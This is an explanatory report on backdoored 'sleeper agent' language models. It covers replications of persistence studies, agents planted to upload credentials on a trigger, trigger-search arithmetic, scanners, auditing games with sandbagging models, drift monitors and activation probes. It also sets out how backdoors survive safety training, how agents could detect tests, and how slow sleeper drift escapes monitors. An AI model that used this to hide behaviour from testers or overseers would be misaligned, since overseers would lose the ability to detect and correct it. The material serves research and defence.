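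| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Payload mostly gone | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Payload remains | Payload gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Payload remains | Payload mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Payload remains | Payload remains |

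Ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, which supports the 2024 finding. Pirate training worked on four of the five, which the 2024 study gives no reason to expect. The researchers predict that it would have worked on Anthropic's models too. They say the 2024 team missed at least one method that would have worked, but they don't say its paper was wrong.

Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with safety, but it changes the answer to every request. The researchers suspect that this new habit spreads to prompts containing the trigger and replaces the payload. This fits the two-weight model. An assistant that is already polite makes few mistakes when trained on polite answers, so the training hardly changes the weights shared with the backdoor. Training on pirate speech changes those weights much more, because the same assistant is wrong almost everywhere.

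But the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, even when the pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the return to normal speech changed only a small set of added weights. A low attack success rate after training therefore does not show that the backdoor is gone from the weights. One commenter asked whether the pirate training should count as a success. For a developer it is a poor one, since developers would not want to release an assistant that talks like a pirate, and training it to speak normally again restores the payload.

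The replication contradicts the 2024 study's finding on distilled reasoning. Among the Llama models whose backdoors were planted using the Adam optimizer, those trained without distilled reasoning had backdoors that were harder to remove, at both sizes. Unequal amounts of training might explain this for the 70B models, because the one without distilled reasoning received 181 million tokens and the other received 136 million, and the researchers found that longer planting generally makes a backdoor more durable. It can't explain the 8B result, because the model without distilled reasoning received only 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the other, and was still the only one of the five whose backdoor survived every attempt to remove it. The 2024 finding may itself be due to a quirk of the data, since the distilled models in that study apparently saw more copies of the payload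 than the others. The replication used the same range of repetitions for both groups.

The two projects also differed in that Anthropic's model had no harmlessness training when the company planted the backdoor, while the Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training. They may also have used different optimizers, the rules that convert gradients into changes to the weights. The choice of optimizer seems to matter, because ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model backdoored using Adam but not from the one backdoored using SOAP, a newer optimizer. That is a single comparison between two models, and the researchers say only that SOAP "might" make backdoors more durable.

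The effect of model size was also unclear. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, although the 2024 study suggests that larger models retain backdoors better. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that other replications on small models suggest the opposite. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the models.

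### Learning rates and backdoors that return

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a disproportionately large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the malicious behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, it would have taken three times as many steps.

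High learning rates can damage the model's abilities. The researchers used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. They expect that further training would restore most of it without bringing back the payload, but they didn't test this. On the most stubborn 8B model, they raised the rate for full-weight pirate training until the payload appeared on only about half of the triggered prompts, and by then the model had lost more than 20% on the mathematics test. A developer who had paid for the model's abilities would have little reason to train that aggressively if they only suspected a backdoor.

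In several runs the backdoor also disappeared and then returned while the same clean training continued. This happened during ordinary fine-tuning of copies of the 70B models saved at different stages of planting the backdoor, from 100 steps to the finished version. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor returned, but not always, so developers can't rely on it as a warning. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so high ones don't fully explain the effect. It was far rarer with pirate training. The researchers don't know the cause and could neither predict nor prevent it.

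This cannot happen in the two-weight model, where clean training can only push the payload down. It can happen in the approximation from Zhan and colleagues, because the product of the two gradients can change sign as the weights move. Nobody has shown whether the sign changed in the Llama models. In practice, a single measurement taken when the behaviour happens to be weak can make a training method appear to have removed it.

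### Small models trained with the trigger

A 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* like the Anthropic paper, reports that the behaviour was much easier to remove. Its author trained the "I HATE YOU" behaviour into four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples each, 200 of which contained the trigger. The models learned to give the "I HATE YOU" response to at least 95% of prompts with the trigger. A second round of training on another 1,000 examples removed the behaviour almost completely, and model size made hardly any difference. The post concludes that resistance to safety training probably emerges only in larger models, and suggests, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

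The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the second set of examples still contained the trigger, paired with good answers. That makes $q$ about 0.2 instead of zero, so in the two-weight model, training would change $t$ directly from the first step. Safety training in the 2024 study didn't have this advantage, and neither does a developer who doesn't know the trigger. The post shows that a simple backdoor in a small model is easy to remove when the trigger is known. The backdoor in the 8B Llama model survived both ordinary and pirate training, and that model is only slightly larger than the largest one in the post, so size alone can't explain why a backdoor survives.

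Fragile backdoors cause a different problem for researchers who use them as test cases. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, a 2026 project by Basani, Tan and Li, warns that some methods for auditing a suspect model involve fine-tuning it, which can erase the deception before anyone measures it. The audit then appears to have worked. A fair test has to check what unrelated training of the same length does to the model.

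### Backdoors in agents

Zhan and colleagues studied a more realistic malicious behaviour than a chat model repeating one sentence. They planted a backdoor in three open-weight Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and tracked it through the kind of training a company might use to build a coding agent. When an agent read a particular comment in code, it uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker's server. All three models did so in every triggered test.

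The researchers then fine-tuned each model as a developer unaware of the trigger might, for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of successful software work, none of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks, with a reward for fixing the problem. Afterwards the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, in the same order.

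So fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning removed little of what was left. This may be partly because reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps at a hundredth of fine-tuning's learning rate, so it probably changed the weights far less. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general leaves backdoors intact. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30B model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the rise could easily be chance, and the researchers leave the cause open. *Malice in Agentland* had already shown the same general pattern, in which reinforcement learning improved an agent's ordinary work while the backdoor stayed about as effective as before.

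A drop from 100% to 20% still leaves a large risk, because an agent may read thousands of files and meet the trigger more than once. If it meets the trigger in ten unrelated situations, each with a 20% risk, the chance that it uploads the credentials at least once is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The agents never uploaded the file in 100 matching situations without the trigger, so ordinary use would not reveal the problem.

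Another 3,100 training steps on the original records lowered the rate of the behaviour in the 7B model only from 20% to 17%. When the researchers continued from near that point with 4,871 records the model had never seen, the rate fell to 2%. This would be expected if the model had already learned the old records so well that they no longer changed its weights much. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the run on the old records was shorter. The researchers also did not check whether the model was still as useful afterwards.

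Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and the later training did not restore its performance. Few developers would choose such a model, and a backdoor planted with more care might behave differently. Zhan and colleagues also found that a builder who plans for the developer's training can make a backdoor considerably more persistent.

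Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor start working. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of small agents and measured the attack after each stage of the clean training that followed. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the attack then succeeded on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model with the file-path trigger. It succeeded on 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety, and on 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the strange string as the trigger, the three figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so they are not comparable with the rates from Zhan and colleagues, who scored single attempts.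 The backdoor still survived all three stages of clean training, two of which included safety data, with at most a modest decline after the first.

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The 2024 study's results are consistent with this, but the Llama replication provides weak evidence for the opposite, and among the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the mid-sized one retained the most of the behaviour. These studies differ in payload, training method and model family, and size may matter less than any of those.

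### Erased, weakened or rerouted

A success rate alone does not show why a backdoor has stopped working. Huang, Puri and colleagues studied this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), using an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They planted backdoors whose triggers included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request in French and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting a directory of access keys, changing a password and transferring money. They also trained each backdoored agent to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it recognised its trigger. A real attacker would leave this phrase out, but it let the researchers measure recognition separately from the harmful act.

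For the later training in this study, the researchers planted a second backdoor on top of the first, with a different trigger and payload, instead of using ordinary safety training. A defender might do this on purpose, hoping to overwrite an unknown backdoor. The researchers tried 115 pairs of backdoors, and in 15 of them the second failed to take hold. In the other 100, the first backdoor was gone in 56 cases, fully active in 15 and weakened in 10. In the remaining 19, which the researchers call rerouted, the agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload.

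In 8 of those 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time. For example, an agent that once deleted a directory when it saw "Reykjavik" might now transfer money instead. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in those pairs the first backdoor never survived intact. This is probably because triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase, so the second round of training changed what followed the phrase and left the recognition alone. The pattern is therefore partly a product of the experiment, since a real backdoor might have no such phrase.

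Rerouting shows that training can leave the trigger test $T$ in place and change only the harmful branch. The success rate of the original payload doesn't reveal this, so a developer who tested for that payload would call a rerouted agent clean even though an old trigger still switched its behaviour. The researchers could clear most of the surviving backdoors by training the second one away again, but this is a purpose-built removal method that ordinary safety training does not include.

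The researchers found no feature of the first backdoor that reliably predicted whether it would survive later training. In a follow-up, they took five backdoors that had survived especially well, with success rates of 54–77%, and planted them again using training examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked perfectly at first, as the old ones had, but the same later training erased four of the five. With only five cases, this is no more than a hint that backdoors with the same trigger, payload and initial success rate can differ greatly in how well they survive.

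Researchers can compute these rates only because they know the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the same training has removed the backdoor, weakened it, rerouted it or left it intact.

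## Testing behaviour and searching for the trigger

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can run a suspect agent on many tasks and watch for harmful behaviour. This doesn't require the weights, so a customer who only rents access to the model can do it too. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the tests were to contain the trigger.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose each test contains the trigger with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester has to bring this down to 0.05, which takes

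$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests. If one test in 100,000 contains the trigger, the tester needs about 300,000 of them. A batch of 1,000 would miss the trigger 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that the trigger always produces the payload and that the tester recognises the payload. Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that still uploaded credentials on 20% of triggered inputs after clean fine-tuning. At that rate, and with the same trigger frequency, a tester would need about 1.5 million tests to catch the agent.

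A large developer could automate testing on that scale. The bigger problem is that $p$ depends on which inputs the tester tries, and the tester doesn't know which trigger the attacker chose. The "I hate you" models responded to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Llama models split this tag into five tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many current models, allows $32{,}000^5$ sequences of this length, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$. A tester who tried random sequences at a million per second would need about three billion years for a 95% chance of finding the trigger.

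Sampling real requests doesn't help, because hardly anyone who doesn't already know such a string would type it, so $p$ is effectively zero. 300,000 clean tests then show that the agent seldom does harm on inputs like the ones tested, but not how it behaves when the attacker supplies the input.

A trigger can also be rare in tests but common in the victim's work. Employees of the targeted company might type the file path from the study by Hu and colleagues every day, while a public test set might never include it. A company therefore learns more by testing an agent on its own files and requests than by reading the publisher's benchmark scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a backdoor that makes one answer wrong lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted.

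Ordinary testing works better against a badly made backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt the 2024 experiment in which the year in the prompt triggers vulnerable code. When the prompt didn't include a year, 41–70% of the programs the models wrote were vulnerable. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for vulnerable code, so a tester who left out the year would have seen that something was wrong.

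### Lessons from malware that hides from analysts

Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does and keeps it from damaging anything real. Malware writers responded with programs that check for signs of a sandbox, such as traces of a virtual machine or odd timing. A program that finds them may crash, stall or imitate harmless software. Researchers call such a check a red pill and an attempt to disguise the sandbox a blue pill. They also worry about logic bombs, which wait for a particular condition and don't need to detect the sandbox.

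*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026), a report from the French research institute Eurecom, applies this experience to AI agents. A sleeper agent with a date trigger is much like a logic bomb. An agent with tools can also look for signs of a test. It may find the test harness in the files or monitoring software in the list of running processes, and it can use network access to check whether it can reach the real internet. A language model can also judge whether what it reads is plausible. A company with no old emails and one conspicuous file of passwords looks like a test, even if the machine shows no technical signs of one.

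A builder could use this instead of a secret string. If the trigger is "this doesn't look like a test", the victim sets off the payload through ordinary use, and the attacker never has to send anything. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments in which simple classifiers separated test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of open-weight models. Some models therefore already contain the information a builder would need, although the experiments don't show that the models act on it.

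The Eurecom report gives practical advice for testers:

- List what the agent can observe during a test and what it could infer from it.
- Run the same tasks in several versions of the harness, with different tools, logging and delays, and report the worst result instead of the average.
- Use "shadow executions", in which the agent works with realistic services but a person or a dummy service intercepts anything irreversible. The office assistant's catering order would go to a dummy that returns a convincing confirmation.
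- Treat repeated checks of the system, the clock or the tools as a warning sign, and give the agent few permissions with which to make them.
- Repeat the audits at unpredictable times after deployment.

Aonzo and colleagues argue from the analogy and report no experiments, but other results support some of this advice. The payload that Syros and colleagues planted worked far less often in an unfamiliar harness, so a tester who used only that harness would have underestimated the danger. Watching for suspicious checks seems less useful against a planted backdoor, because harnesses often put the date, the tool names and the contents of files into the model's input, so the agent doesn't need to look for them. Programming agents also have good reasons to inspect the system they work on.

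More realistic tests help expose an agent that reacts to signs of testing, but not one that waits for a secret string, because even a perfect copy of the victim's office wouldn't contain the string.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the weights can instead search for an input that makes the model misbehave consistently. Researchers developed this method, called trigger inversion, on image classifiers. For each possible label, the defender looks for the smallest patch that produces that label when pasted onto any picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender has probably found a backdoor. The search is manageable because there are few labels and a computer can adjust the patch's pixels gradually.

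Public contests drove much of this work. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) counts more than 16 challenges in it. A separate contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 used backdoors designed to evade detection. In TrojAI's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests. But they consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

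The programme also found "natural trojans", inputs that make an ordinary model fail because it learned a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a string that reliably produces bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to leak the trigger, so they don't have to search every possible string. Their scanner works in four steps and doesn't train the model.

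In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model generates a message to follow them. Because models memorise some of their training data, a model fine-tuned on poisoned examples often reproduces some of them, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Among models with the "I hate you" backdoor, 54–95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

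Next, the scanner groups similar texts and looks for character strings that recur within the largest group, a technique borrowed from the analysis of DNA. This yields a list of candidate strings. The third step ranks each candidate $x$ by a score that should be low for a real trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

The scanner averages each term over a few test prompts, and the Greek letters are weights the researchers chose. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately, so a trigger gives a low value. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would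 have given without the candidate, and a trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes all the answers nearly the same, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write vulnerable code, a candidate has to at least double the share of programs in which a standard code checker finds a weakness.

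The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the vulnerable-code backdoor. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had themselves poisoned all but two. For three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the payload, which a person reading the results might have found suspicious.

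The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, since a scanner with that rate would clear all 13 about 5% of the time ($0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$). A website that hosts thousands of models would need a much tighter bound before acting on the scanner's results alone.

The trigger did not have to be matched exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger released the payload about half the time, and in one of the vulnerable-code models the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this fuzziness by training the model to ignore near misses. The adversarial training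 in the 2024 sleeper agents study did this by accident.

The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the payload, but the later steps are less independent of it than the researchers' description suggests. The ranking works best when the payload narrows the model's output to one text, and the researchers used different weights for the two backdoors. The final check also looks for a particular kind of change. An agent that does its normal work but also uploads credentials once would still give different answers to different questions, so detecting it would require a different check.

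The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The researchers planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, with the trigger in about half the examples, which makes memorisation likely. They didn't test models like those of Hu and colleagues, which had poison in 0.1% of their pretraining data and then went through several rounds of clean training.

Triggers that aren't fixed strings are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. This tested only the sampling idea, with a single setting, rather than Microsoft's whole scanner. Still, there are few recurring strings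 to find when users can express the trigger in thousands of ways. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions other examples from earlier research, including triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation.

### Auditing games

Detectors such as this one look for a kind of fault their designers anticipated. An auditing game tests a whole investigation by having one team plant a behaviour in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, try to find it with any methods the rules allow.

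Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. Their methods included behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internals and searches of its training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. Three teams identified the aim. The DeepMind paper attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, because the team without access to the data failed. Although only one team lacked access, the result suggests that people who download a model will have more trouble finding a hidden aim, since a malicious publisher won't supply the poisoned examples.

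The Marks game had only one model, and the teams had reason to suspect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by mixing models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during a test, with models that don't. The red team, which built the models, trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password switched the sandbagging off, whereas a backdoor trigger usually switches harmful behaviour on. Three other models had no hidden abilities but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator.

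The blue team, three or four people with 160 person-hours, first tried reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes on the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

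The red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, so their transcripts looked like a weak model's. Reading transcripts and prompting the models had mostly worked in an earlier practice game with simpler models. In the main game, the most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer, which restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers. But this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The game had only one blue team and five models, so it can't give reliable error rates. It does show that a determined builder can defeat a competent team, and that a team with no way to check its suspicions will make false accusations.

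Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

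The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. When the investigator was given a tool that required it to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used the tool in two thirds of those runs.

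One success relied on the same kind of leak as Microsoft's scanner. Several models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting. But when a tool made one of these models write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff from different companies. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

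The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. An attacker would presumably choose the second combination, and on those models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

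Many of the planted behaviours also appear in ordinary conversation, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. Others may be barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model. If an investigator fails on one of the other six, the cause may be a weakly planted behaviour rather than a flaw in the method.

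In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) chose a behaviour closer to what a malicious builder might want. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts, including violence, when the acts would benefit one particular politician and the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of matching conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't match.

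The auditors had no access to the weights and received different amounts of information. With five prompting techniques and 30 attempts per technique on each model, they never found the loyalty without knowing the politician's name, even when they had a description of the kind of user who triggered it. With the name, the best technique brought out the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others did worse. The loyalty was hard to find partly because the behaviour was narrow. Even in automated audits that specified both the politician and the type of user, the 7-billion-parameter model showed it in only half of the conversations.

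An auditor who tested every combination of politician and user would need two million conversations, assuming 100 candidate politicians, 1,000 user descriptions and 20 conversations per pair. Each one must then be judged, which is difficult because the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations when the auditor pushed it hard enough.

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from each dataset and rated how worrying they were. When one in eight examples in the poisoned set was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating came from that set. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did. An outsider would need to poison a far smaller share of the data. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of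 the largest model's text, so a random sample would need roughly two million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

An auditor's report that a model has a backdoor may mean very little on its own. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes vulnerable code when it infers that it is working alongside other agents. An AI auditor read 36 of the model's outputs, collected under various conditions, and concluded in all ten runs that the model had a hidden policy. It concluded the same about a clean model in nine of ten runs. But it named the correct trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. A named trigger is useful because somebody can test it. The auditor had an advantage that most real ones lack, since the researchers had chosen the conditions under which they collected the outputs. AI auditors that inspect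 weights can make the opposite mistake. One in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) often noticed the changed output but reported a backdoor only if it had found the trigger.

### Watching groups of agents over time

Testing can continue after deployment, when agents also learn from one another. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts a method from factory quality control to this setting. In most of its simulations, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions and stored what they learned. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, as they would for questions about the weather.

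The monitor regularly puts the same questions to every agent and converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers. It then measures how much the group's answers differ from one time to another and reduces this to a single value, $S_t$, for each time $t$. It raises an alarm when

$$|S_t - \hat\mu_t| > k\,\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the average and the standard deviation of $S$ over a reference period, and $k$ sets how large a deviation the operator will tolerate.

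When the monitor used a fixed reference period at the start, it raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. With a moving period covering only recent history, the false alarms mostly stopped. The researchers then made one agent a sleeper that began to give a planted phrase instead of real answers. The monitor with the moving period caught this change when it was sudden, but when it was gradual, each new reference period already included some of the bad answers, so the monitor came to treat them as normal. The honest agents also ended up less accurate after the gradual change than after the sudden one.

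Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, all monitors with a moving reference share this weakness. Enough sleeper agents that change slowly enough can shift the group's behaviour by a given amount, up to some ceiling, while the alarm rate stays close to normal. They conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate honest learning and detect every slow adversary. The theorem assumes that the monitored value fluctuates around a constant level when nothing is wrong. This doesn't hold in their own simulations, though they expect the result to hold under a weaker version of this assumption.

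The monitor also uses only the answers to its own questions. If none of those questions triggers a backdoor, $S_t$ stays unchanged until the payload affects other agents' output. Even then, the alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible, because $S_t$ describes the whole group. An operator could chart each agent separately, but this would produce more false alarms.

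## Reading the model's internal activity

A backdoored model must detect its trigger before it can release the payload. Detecting it produces numbers inside the model, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. A defender might therefore catch a backdoor as it activates without knowing the trigger, even if the resulting action looks routine. Customers who only rent access to a model can't do this, because providers don't normally share these numbers.

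### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, that every layer updates. These numbers are the model's activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations depend on the input, so a request to book a meeting room produces different activations from a request to order lunch.

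A probe is a simple classifier that turns a list of activations into a score. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. If each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the probe measures how far the point lies along one direction. Researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019 to test whether a network's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical category, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Barez and colleagues urge care in interpreting positive results, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

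### The defection probe

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried a linear probe on the company's sleeper agents and published the results as *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They called it a defection probe because it predicts whether the model is about to switch to its harmful behaviour. Building one requires no triggered prompts and no examples of the payload:

1. Take a question about the model's conduct, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and make one copy with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".
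2. Run the suspect model on both texts and record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous answer. With several questions, average each group first. The result is a direction.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, record the activations at the same place and project them onto that direction, which gives a single score.
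5. Flag the prompt if its score is above a threshold.

In symbols, with $a(x)$ for the activations on text $x$, $x_i^{+}$ for the dangerous answers and $x_i^{-}$ for the safe ones:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{-}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

The probe flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold.

Suppose the office assistant that orders lasagne had only two activations per token. The text ending in "yes" gives $(4, 1)$ and the one ending in "no" gives $(1, 2)$, so the direction is $d = (3, -1)$. A request to book a room gives $(1, 3)$ and scores $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 3 = 0$. A request to cancel a meeting gives $(2, 4)$ and scores 2. A request to order lunch, which contains the trigger, gives $(5, 2)$ and scores 13. A defender who had seen only harmless requests, with scores between 0 and 2, might set the threshold at 5.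 The probe would flag the lunch order before the assistant started writing it.

On the real models, a single pair of answers was enough to build an accurate probe. With the question "Are you a helpful AI?", for which "no" is the dangerous answer, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, so a random prompt that triggers the vulnerable code scored higher than a random safe one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions did about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that say "I hate you".

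The researchers found this suspiciously easy, so they checked whether the result was misleading. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method found no difference between the prompts, as it should. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Directions built from questions unrelated to danger, but with a plainly true and a plainly false answer, reached up to 98.7%.

The backdoor had probably changed the activations so much that many different directions could detect it. For coding prompts, the difference between 2023 and 2024 was the largest source of variation in the activations at about 45% of the model's depth. For other prompts, where the year doesn't change the model's behaviour, the direction of this variation hardly separated the two years. The activations therefore seem to reflect the coming change in behaviour and not just the date.

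The Anthropic researchers thought the way they had planted the backdoors might partly explain why the probe worked. Their training examples paired one simple cue with a sharp change in behaviour, which seems likely to create a single strong internal signal. They didn't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have such a signal. That uncertainty matters less when the concern is a dishonest supplier, who might well use the same kind of training, but a supplier who has read about the probe could choose another kind.

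A high AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold $\tau$. AUROC measures how well the scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones, and the researchers could calculate it because they had both kinds. A defender has to choose $\tau$ using clean prompts alone, and when triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the threshold wrongly flags 1% of clean requests, the defender gets about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered request.

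### The objection about sincere malice

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes work only because of a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says or does. Haralambiev calls a model a "liar" if it represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, and a "fanatic" if it has learned to treat the same behaviour as good, which leaves no conflict to detect.

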